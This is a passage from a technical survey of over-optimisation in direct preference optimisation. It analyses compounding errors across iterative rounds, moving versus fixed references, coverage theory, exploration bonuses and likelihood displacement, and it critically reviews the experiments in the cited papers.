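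Errors that change between rounds add up more slowly than errors that repeat. If each round had a new labeller, with independent errors of typical size 0.2, the total error after three rounds would typically be $0.2\sqrt{3} \approx 0.35$, which multiplies the odds by about 32 instead of 403. A reward model retrained on similar data probably repeats many of its old errors, so its errors should multiply the odds by a factor between 32 and 403.

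Kim, Yun and colleagues argue against updating the reference model each round, even when the labeller is perfect. If people prefer one response to another 55.5% of the time, its reward advantage is 0.22. After ten exact rounds, the policy's log-ratio to the original model implies an advantage of 2.2 and a preference of 90%, and with more rounds the policy collapses onto a single response. They make this argument about REBEL, which fits the policy's log-ratios to differences in a reward model's scores, and extend it to on-policy DPO. Their simplest remedy is to keep the original model as the reference. The alternative is to keep updating the reference but subtract $\beta_c \log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$ from the reward to offset what the policy learned in earlier rounds. At $\beta_c = \beta$ this is equivalent to a fixed reference. At a smaller $\beta_c$, the compounding levels off at $\beta/\beta_c$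 times the effect of one round.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) studies a related loop, for tasks where a program can check the answer, and concludes that a moving reference helps when the original model gives good responses a low probability, but not when it gives them zero probability. Suppose a good response has a probability of one in a million and a reward 0.5 above all the others. At $\beta = 0.1$, one exact round raises its probability to 0.015%, and further rounds with a fixed reference would leave it there. Three rounds with a moving reference raise it to 77%.

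In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds on Llama-3.2-3B, updating the reference each round. The first round used human preference pairs, and for the next two a fixed reward model labelled the policy's own responses. Fu and Xue swapped the labels of 10% of the pairs at random. The win rate over the supervised starting model peaked in round two and fell in round three. Fu and Xue attribute the fall to label noise that each new reference inherits. But on average, random swaps only weaken preferences, turning an 80% preference into 74%, and do not reverse them. Consistent errors in the reward model could explain the fall just as well. Fu and Xue propose using a weighted average of all the earlier policies as the next reference, which should slow the build-up of both kinds of error.

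### When the policy labels its own samples

In self-labelling, the policy's implicit reward determines which response wins. If the labels are sampled with the probabilities the policy already predicts and the reference stays fixed, training on them does not change the policy, so an inflated reward stays just as inflated.

With a moving reference, the same labels do move the policy. They encode the margins $\beta \log(\pi_t/\pi_{t-1})$ from the last round, and the new policy must now reproduce those margins relative to $\pi_t$. This gives

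$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)},$$

so each round repeats the last change. In the earlier example with three responses, one round of DPO could take $y_3$ from 1% to 90% without any label to support it. A round of self-labelling then takes it from 0.90 to 0.9998. The odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ go from 9 to 81, although the human labels supported only 9. Further rounds behave as if the first round's implicit reward were a frozen labeller. The growth is faster still if the policy scores its samples relative to the original model while the training reference moves, because the log-ratio then doubles every round.

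Always labelling the higher-scored response the winner pushes the policy further than sampling labels from its predicted win rates. With sampled labels, a gap of 0.22 produces a 55.5% win rate, which the policy already predicts. With hard labels the win rate is 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum. The gradient on a pair with gap $g$ is proportional to $\sigma(-g)$, which is largest for near-ties, where the scores give the least reason to favour either response. To predict its own hard labels with just 90% confidence, the policy needs a gap of 2.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, that means shifting the odds between the two responses by a factor of $e^{22}$, or 3.6 billion. Resetting the reference does not create a minimum, so only early stopping or a limit on what the network can express halts the growth.

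In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove an apparently opposing result. Their reward is the log-probability $\log \pi_t$ instead of a ratio, and their reference is the previous round's policy. An exact step then raises every probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales, so at $\beta = 0.1$ three responses with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% go to 92%, 4% and 4%. The theorem bounds how often the final policy fails to put nearly all its probability on its own most likely response, and the bound falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ pairs per round.

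This guarantee does not depend on external preferences. An exact step never changes which response is most likely, so the 90% policy would satisfy the theorem by writing $y_3$ almost every time. Fu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. Their result is useful where a model's most likely answer is usually right.

They also claim that iteration removes the dependence on the starting model. The bound is proportional to

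$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability for its favourite response. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives its favourite on any prompt in any round. Since the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, $1/c$ is at least $\kappa_0$. The first term is therefore always at least as large as the second, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

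### How outside labels expose an inflated reward

Inflating the probability of $y_3$ also makes it easier to judge, because more sampled pairs compare it with a different response. The share rises from 2% under the reference to 18% under the policy that gives $y_3$ 90% probability.

Suppose the true rewards are those of the 1% policy. People would then prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$ 48.5% of the time, whereas the 90% policy predicts 65%. In 1,000 pairs from the 90% policy, about 162 compare $y_3$ with $y_1$, and $y_3$ wins about 79 of them instead of the predicted 105, a difference of four standard errors. In 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, only about ten compare these two responses, and the difference is around one standard error, too small to notice.

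Adding the 1,000 new pairs to the old labels and refitting against the original reference lowers the probability of $y_3$ from 90% to about 1%, with a one-standard-error range of 0.2% to 5%. The range is wide because at $\beta = 0.1$ a small error in a win rate becomes a large error in the odds.

A later round can undo the correction, because the corrected policy rarely produces $y_3$ and the next 1,000 pairs contain only about 20 comparisons that involve it. If training uses that batch alone, an error of one standard error in $y_3$'s favour is enough to bring it back to nearly half of the output. Adding each batch to the earlier ones, as Dong and colleagues do, avoids this. Late correction is also harder, because once self-labelling has raised $y_3$ to 99.98% of the output, almost every pair contains $y_3$ twice and only 0.04% of pairs compare it with anything else.

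Kim, Bai and colleagues give the general rule for responses that do not influence one another. One gradient step changes a response's log-ratio in proportion to how often the response appears in the data and to the gap between its true and predicted win rates. The log-ratio of an overrated response therefore falls quickly if the policy writes that response often.

This correction depends on accurate labels. A reward model that also gives $y_3$ a 65% chance of beating $y_1$ would confirm the inflated reward with every batch. If the preferences do not come from a reward, the correction also has no true reward to converge to. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* considers cyclic preferences, where A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and proves that iterative DPO can cycle indefinitely when its samples and reference follow the current policy.

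### Why each batch can be more informative than the last

Kim, Yun and colleagues give the most complete theory of on-policy DPO with outside labels. They consider policies proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ is a response's feature vector and $\theta$ is a vector of learned weights with length at most $R$. Under their feature-based definition of coverage, a sampling policy covers the target with constant $C$ if, in every direction of feature space, the target's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampled ones. $C(r)$ is the worst such constant among policies whose weights lie within distance $r$ of the target's. It is 1 when $r$ is zero and never exceeds $e^{2r}$.

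A round of DPO on $n$ fresh pairs takes a policy at distance $r_k$ to a distance $r_{k+1}$ that, with high probability, satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{A\, C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects the other constants and a logarithm. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target than the old one. Every policy that close has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and the next error smaller. Kim, Yun and colleagues call this the *coverage improvement principle*.

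For example, if $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the starting distance is 5, $n = 22{,}000A$ and the bound holds with equality, the distance falls to 1 after the first round, 0.018 after the second and 0.007 after the third. If all three batches came from the starting policy, the coverage constant would stay at 22,000 and the distance after three rounds would be 0.58.

A lower bound for offline learning supports the comparison with on-policy DPO. In a worst-case family of problems, no method that learns only from $n$ pairs sampled from the starting policy can have a typical error below the order of $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs about $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, and the total number of pairs is the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. If $R = 10$, $C(R)$ is one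 million and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, offline learning needs 10 billion pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 7 million, ignoring constants.

Kim, Yun and colleagues call this an exponential separation. That is true of the factor that multiplies the coverage constant, which is $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for on-policy DPO instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The total for on-policy DPO still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is very small, because even perfect coverage does not remove the noise in the labels.

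The guarantee holds only when each batch exceeds a threshold proportional to $C(R)$. The first batch comes from the starting policy, so poor initial coverage requires extra labels in that round, however much coverage improves later. The theorem's constants are far too large for choosing a real batch size. Even when $\beta R = 1$, which keeps rewards bounded, the threshold is at least about $2{,}800\,d^2$ times $C(R)$ for $d$ features with Euclidean distance. A more practical corollary shows that when coverage improves quickly enough, the middle batches can be small, and most of the labels should go to the first round, where coverage is poor, and the last, where precision matters.

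The proof also assumes that the policy class contains the target and that labels follow the true preference probabilities exactly. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that with any other labeller, the policy converges to that labeller's preferences. They make this explicit in a variant that learns directly from a reward model's score differences. Without label noise, the variant's error can fall as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, but more rounds don't remove the reward model's own error.

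The first experiment trained a Pythia model of about one billion parameters to summarise posts, with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds, and the comparison model trained for five passes over the first round's data. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model made large gains, while the comparison model levelled off and then declined after its first pass.

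The second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, with a fixed reward model called ArmoRM as the labeller. The score is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO, fixed reference | 32.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
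| REBEL, moving reference | 32.0 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with reward calibration | 32.0 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

DPO trained for three passes on fixed data reached 41.3. On-policy training did better in both experiments, but the on-policy models also received new labels every round, so fresh sampling and the larger number of labels both contributed to the improvement.

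Kim, Yun and colleagues attribute REBEL's late decline to the compounding they predicted. The decline is under one point, and the settings fit this explanation poorly. REBEL's equivalent of $\beta$ was $10^{-6}$ in round one, $10^{-4}$ in round two and $10^{-2}$ after that. With exact optimisation, rounds four and five together would have added only about 0.02% to the accumulated effect of the first three. The number and size of the training steps, which the formula does not include, must have determined how far the policy actually moved.

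### Good responses that the policy never writes

On-policy labelling corrects overestimates much better than underestimates, because overrated responses turn up in the samples, where labellers can mark them down, while underrated responses stay too rare for labellers to mark up.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves this using an example with two responses. The good response has a reward of 1 and the other 0.5, and the reference policy gives the good one a probability of $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. Online DPO draws both members of each pair from the current policy. Until it draws the good response, every pair contains the other response twice, so the loss is the same for every policy and gives no signal to move away from the reference. With a probability of at least 37%, this lasts for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ pairs, and the policy stays at least 0.125 below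 the optimum throughout. The number of pairs is about six at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

The strong dependence on $\beta$ helps to reconcile this with more optimistic results. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that sampling without deliberate exploration is efficient under a KL penalty, with a total shortfall that grows only as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for a response is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times the reference's, so responses that the optimal policy often gives cannot be arbitrarily rare under the reference. But the bound on the shortfall contains the same factor, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$.

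Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, judges the learned reward only by whether it ranks the best response first. For online DPO with a fixed reference, the total loss from wrong first choices then stays below a constant however long training runs, if every reward function under consideration separates its best response from the runner-up by some minimum gap. The constant can again be very large when $\beta$ is small.

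Xie and colleagues' own answer is XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to online DPO. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, $\tilde y$, from the reference. The new policy minimises the usual DPO loss plus

$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i),$$

so among policies that fit the labels about equally well, training favours those that give less probability to what the reference usually writes. The freed probability goes to responses that have had little testing. This is a form of optimism. In DPO's change of variables, $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the best KL-penalised reward available for a prompt, and it equals a response's true reward minus its implicit reward. Lowering the implicit reward of known responses therefore amounts to assuming that something better exists elsewhere.

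In the example with three responses, the bonus favours the 90% policy over the 1% policy. By design, it favours the kind of unsupported reward that would count as over-optimisation if training ended there. In XPO, the next round of labels shows whether the guess was right, and a wrong guess uses up some samples. The method's safety therefore depends on how reliable the labeller is, and the policy needs more labels after the last optimistic round.

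With the bonus, the number of pairs needed depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover the policies under consideration, instead of how well the reference does. In the two-response problem, this coverage constant is at most 2. But the number of pairs also includes a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 55 for a range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove this exponential dependence by basing exploration on preferences instead of rewards. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that related bonuses can fail to produce optimism at all under a KL penalty.

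Another option is to change the sampler and keep the same loss. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses uniform sampling over all responses, and mixtures that add pairs in which one response is weighted towards high reward and the other towards low. Uniform sampling would compare $y_3$ with another response in 44% of pairs. It would produce gibberish if applied to all possible strings of text, so a practical version has to start from a narrower pool. Kim, Yun and colleagues take half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen so that the labels constrain the estimate in every direction of feature space. They prove that two rounds then suffice whatever the starting coverage, but constructing the distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over responses for every prompt.

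Xie and colleagues tested XPO in three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the original model as the reference throughout. After the last round, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO without the bonus. They warn that changing the random seed alone can move win rates by 3 to 4 points. The experiment departed from the theory by drawing both responses from the current policy, and it set the bonus to zero in the last round.

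## Training runs on a fixed set of preferences

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary DPO training over-optimises by training many models on one fixed dataset and measuring quality as each model moved away from its starting point. Quality rose and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues had found with explicit reward models.

### Quality peaks early

Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts using the TL;DR dataset, which has about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They fine-tuned Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries, then trained them on the pairs for one epoch, or one pass through the data. They tested each model size with seven values of $\beta$ and three losses, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset, and the share the model won, its win rate,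 served as a proxy for true quality. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences between runs mean little.

The three losses differ in how they treat a pair that is already in the right order. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) penalises the squared distance between the gap and 1, so its loss rises again once the gap exceeds 1. The loss in Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) stops falling once the gap reaches 1.

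With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Runs with a loose KL budget, meaning a small $\beta$, typically did best after about 25% of the epoch and then got worse as the divergence kept rising. The decline started before the models had seen any pair twice, so repeated passes over the same examples can't explain it.

The 1B model moved furthest from its reference and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation. IPO kept the divergence lower than the other losses and showed little or no decline at 6.9B. SLiC's loss has a stopping point, as IPO's does, but SLiC behaved much like DPO, which suggests that IPO's advantage comes from its penalty for overshooting.

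All these runs used the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that the best DPO learning rate on one combined measure doubled when Llama models grew from 1B to 3B parameters. The best rate also differed between two other combined measures at every size tested, up to 8B. So the position of the peak probably depends on the training settings and on how one measures quality.

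The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO, $d(a - b\log d)$, also fits these curves, with the win rate in place of the gold score and $d$ again the square root of the KL divergence. (The paper writes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for $a$ and $b$, but this $\beta$ is not DPO's.) The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula has half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well as the formula does. The runs are therefore better evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that the curve has this logarithmic form.

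The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, the correlation disappeared. The loss predicted the win rate no better. This fits the earlier example of a policy whose rewards looked accurate on the reference's samples, although it wrote an unsupported response 90% of the time.

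Rafailov and colleagues saw similar curves for Gemma2-2B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, but lacked the computing power to test models larger than 6.9B. Experiments from 2026 extend the result to newer but only slightly larger models. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs and found that their own modified loss was more robust to over-optimisation than DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that, in experiments on Llama-3-8B and 7B models, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss did not pick the best checkpoint, as expected from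 the missing correlation in the Pythia runs.

### A tree with one preference pair

A win rate doesn't show which responses gain probability, and a model could write too many summaries to list. Rafailov and colleagues therefore built a task small enough to track every possible response. The policy makes three choices in a row with three options each, which gives 27 possible paths through a tree. It is a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and uses the same weights for every path. They trained it to imitate three of the paths and then trained it on a single preference between two of those three, with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5.

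DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability onto a few paths outside the data. The two paths in the preference pair could lose most of their probability. The pattern was similar at all three values of $\beta$. DPO's results were noisy, and in one run the preferred path appeared to keep much of its probability. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the noise to the many policies that fit a single label equally well.

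This differs from the earlier case, in which each response had its own logit and training slightly lowered the probability of the uncovered response. The recurrent network's shared weights probably explain the difference. The set-up exaggerates the effect, because DPO's loss has no minimum when the only label is never contradicted. The tree also has no true rewards, so the experiment shows that probability moves away from the responses in the data but can't show that the policy gets worse.

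### Where the probability goes in language models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used statements that a model must agree or disagree with in a single token. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten prompts. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but the displacement was benign because variants such as "yes" gained probability. When OLMo-1B was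 trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most.

A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that token. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose these vectors had one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, so a step of one unit moves the state by +1. The scores of "Never" and "No" fall by 2 and 1, and the score of "Yes" rises by 1. The step has raised "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it has raised "Yes" relative to both.

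For longer responses, the corresponding quantity is the *CHES score*,

$$\langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2,$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the preferred and the rejected response. A high score means that the two responses look similar to the model's output layer. Razin and colleagues trained on separate subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, chosen by their score. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring subset they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss.

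Displaced probability can also go to the token that is already most likely. Lowering one token's log-probability raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the rejected response contains the 1% token. One gradient step of size 1 against that token raises the top token to 80% and lowers the other three. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and notes that it is stronger when the rejected response is already improbable. If the preferred response has a token at the same position after the same text, raising that token's log-probability cancels the effect on the other tokens. This cancellation stops once the two responses diverge, because their later tokens follow different text.

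Small increases in each token's probability can add up to a large implicit reward. If the probability of every token in a 100-token response rises from 80% to 95%, the whole response becomes about 29 million times more likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit reward rises by 1.7, even if no labeller has compared the response with another.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, where preferred and rejected responses both lost probability while high-confidence outputs gained it. The pattern can also occur when preferred responses gain probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a run in which the log-probability of preferred responses rose as intended, but a non-preferred output that had been likely from the start also became more likely.

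Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, argue instead that the lost probability disperses at random over unseen responses. They trained a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it as the unseen ones gained. But with only two unseen responses, this experiment can't distinguish dispersion from concentration.

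Yan and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient on the rejected response grows without limit as its probability nears zero, while the gradient on the preferred response vanishes. This is true of gradients with respect to probabilities, but a language model adjusts logits, and converting the gradients to logits multiplies them by the probability, which removes the imbalance. They acknowledge in an appendix that the two token-level gradients are of similar size. They also argue that explicit reward models escape the problem because their gradients on the two responses are balanced, but DPO's gradients are equally balanced when taken with respect to its implicit reward. The squeezing effect doesn't depend on an imbalance, so it better explains how the probabilities of both responses can fall.

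### Whether falling likelihood is a problem

Rafailov and colleagues object that the likelihood of preferred responses ought to fall. If fine-tuning has made the reference policy imitate the preferred responses, those responses resemble samples from the reference, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

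The right-hand side is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference, even if every change is an improvement. For example, if the reference produces a good response half the time and a bad one the other half, and training raises the good response's share to 90%, the average log-probability of the reference's samples falls by 0.51. In the Pythia runs, the win rate first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, then fell as their likelihood dropped further.

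The mathematics experiments by Yan and colleagues support the objection, although the paper treats falling likelihood as a defect. They trained 13B and 33B Baichuan2 models on four mixtures of preference pairs. Preferred responses came from either the 33B model or the dataset's own solutions, and rejected responses came from either the 33B model or a weaker Qwen model. The 33B model's responses served as approximately on-policy data for both sizes. GPT-4 graded the results. For the 13B model, the share of answers with full marks and the change in log-probability per token were as follows.

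| Preferred responses | Rejected responses | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math | Change, preferred | Change, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | – | 6.0% | 46.3% | – | – |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | 7.9% | 52.8% | −0.050 | −0.059 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | 4.8% | 47.9% | +0.051 | −0.306 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | 4.3% | 41.2% | +0.068 | −0.174 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2% | 39.5% | +0.085 | −0.116 |

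The preferred responses became less likely only in the mixture that gave the best results. A drop of 0.05 in log-probability per token makes a 200-token solution about 22,000 times less likely, yet the model solved more problems.

Rafailov and colleagues go further and say that the likelihood of preferred responses must fall for a model to improve. The 33B model is a counterexample. When it was trained to prefer dataset solutions to Qwen answers, the preferred responses became more likely, and its share of full marks on MATH still rose from 25.7% to 28.6%.

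In safety training, the responses that gain probability can be the ones the developer wanted to suppress. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and refusals were labelled as preferred over compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model determined which was preferred. After training, Llama's refusal rate on the training requests had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out requests.

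Breaking the ties at random had much the same effect, so a bias in the reward model was not the cause. A comparison of two refusals contains no information about compliance. The data therefore didn't cover compliant answers to those requests, even though both responses were fresh samples from the model. On-policy sampling doesn't guarantee useful coverage when both samples are of the same kind. The refusal rate also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of compliant answers.

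Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred response also prevented it, but training on the filtered data raised refusals more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) repeats the distinction between harmless and catastrophic displacement and suggests that tasks such as extracting facts from text may benefit when probability concentrates on the correct tokens. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the risk is greater in mathematics because only a few responses are correct.

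### Coverage, label noise and length

Missing coverage, wrong labels and a bias towards long answers could each produce the hump in the Pythia curves. Changing $\beta$ affects the influence of all three at once, so those runs can't separate their effects.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward was explained by response length, using samples from the trained models. Length explained more for the 1B model than for the larger ones, which fits the idea that weaker models rely on simple features and over-optimise sooner. But length also explained more under tight KL budgets, even though quality declined under loose ones. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8B model's loss changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as divergence grew. Length is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of over-optimisation.

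Length also makes displacement harder to measure. Inner products between the internal states of current models are nearly always positive, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the CHES score. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, and they adjusted for length before filtering their safety data.

Xu and colleagues tried to distinguish the effect of noisy labels from that of a mismatch between model and data. They trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The target label favoured the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

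| Training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 41.6% |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% |
| DPO after further fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% |
| PPO with an explicit reward model | 99.5% |

The gain from further fine-tuning is evidence that the mismatch matters, although the fine-tuning also taught the model safe answers directly. The filtering results are weaker evidence about noise than Xu and colleagues suggest. Training on a label that correctly picks the better of two unsafe responses can still raise the probability of unsafe text. Pairs in which both responses are safe are labelled for helpfulness, so dropping them removes a competing goal, and helpfulness did fall.

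When the model instead wrote new responses and a learned reward model labelled them, two rounds of DPO reached 99.7% safety. Helpfulness stayed far below PPO's even after four rounds. Both the responses and the labeller changed, so this result doesn't show which caused the safety gain.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) includes a control that Xu and colleagues lack, fine-tuning alone. On Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO applied directly to a Qwen chat model won 46.9% of decided comparisons against the original model, DPO after fine-tuning on the data won 82.0%, and fine-tuning without DPO won 79.0%. For Gemma, the three figures were 47.1%, 54.2% and 50.1%. Fine-tuning therefore accounted for most of the improvement over direct DPO for Qwen, and nearly half of it for Gemma.

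Programming tests remove most label noise, because running a program shows whether it passes. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on correct and incorrect solutions from CodeContest, a collection of competition problems. Before preference training, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems, with up to ten submissions selected from 1,000 samples. PPO raised this to 22.4%. After one epoch of DPO, the model solved 0.0% and produced many meaningless fragments of code. Noisy labels can't explain this collapse. Unsuitable training settings might, since one failed run doesn't show how DPO would have performed with a different $\beta$ or learning rate. Iterative DPO reached only 3.2%, well below the starting model.

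*What Matters in Data for DPO?* comes closer to isolating coverage by varying the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model on prompts from UltraFeedback, with five responses per prompt ranked by a 27-billion-parameter reward model. They measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

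Raising the preferred response from low to best quality lifted the score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was always the worst one. Changing the rejected response moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5 when the preferred response was always the best one. In a further test with identical preferred responses, a wider quality gap between the two sides added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Simply fine-tuning on the best responses gave a score of 35.8, so most of the benefit came from having good responses in the data.

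In the single-token experiments, training on a comparison of "No" with "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The paper's claim that DPO cannot promote responses missing from the preference data therefore does not hold for real networks.

Adding some of the model's own samples as rejected responses raised the score, and the gain was larger when the preferred responses were of high quality. When these samples made up 10% of the data, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality preferred responses and from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

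## Changes to the loss that restrain unsupported rewards

Several changes to DPO's loss aim to prevent over-optimisation without new preference labels. Existing labels contain no direct evidence about responses that nobody has compared, so each method relies on a rule instead, such as staying near the reference model or assuming the worst. These rules do not establish whether those responses are good.

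The earlier example with three responses can be used to compare the rules. Nobody compared $y_3$ with another response, and the reference policy generates it 1% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's loss is the same for the policy that gives $y_3$ a probability of 1% (the 1% policy) and the one that gives it 90% (the 90% policy).

### Limits on the margin and on lost probability

Azar and colleagues designed IPO in 2023 because DPO pushes the gap in implicit reward towards infinity when one response wins every recorded comparison with another. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts their argument that a learned reward model provides some regularisation, which DPO loses by not using one.

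IPO maximises the probability of winning instead of a reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies the opponents and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the exact optimum multiplies the odds between two responses by at most $e^{1/\tau}$. On labelled pairs, the objective becomes the loss

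$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

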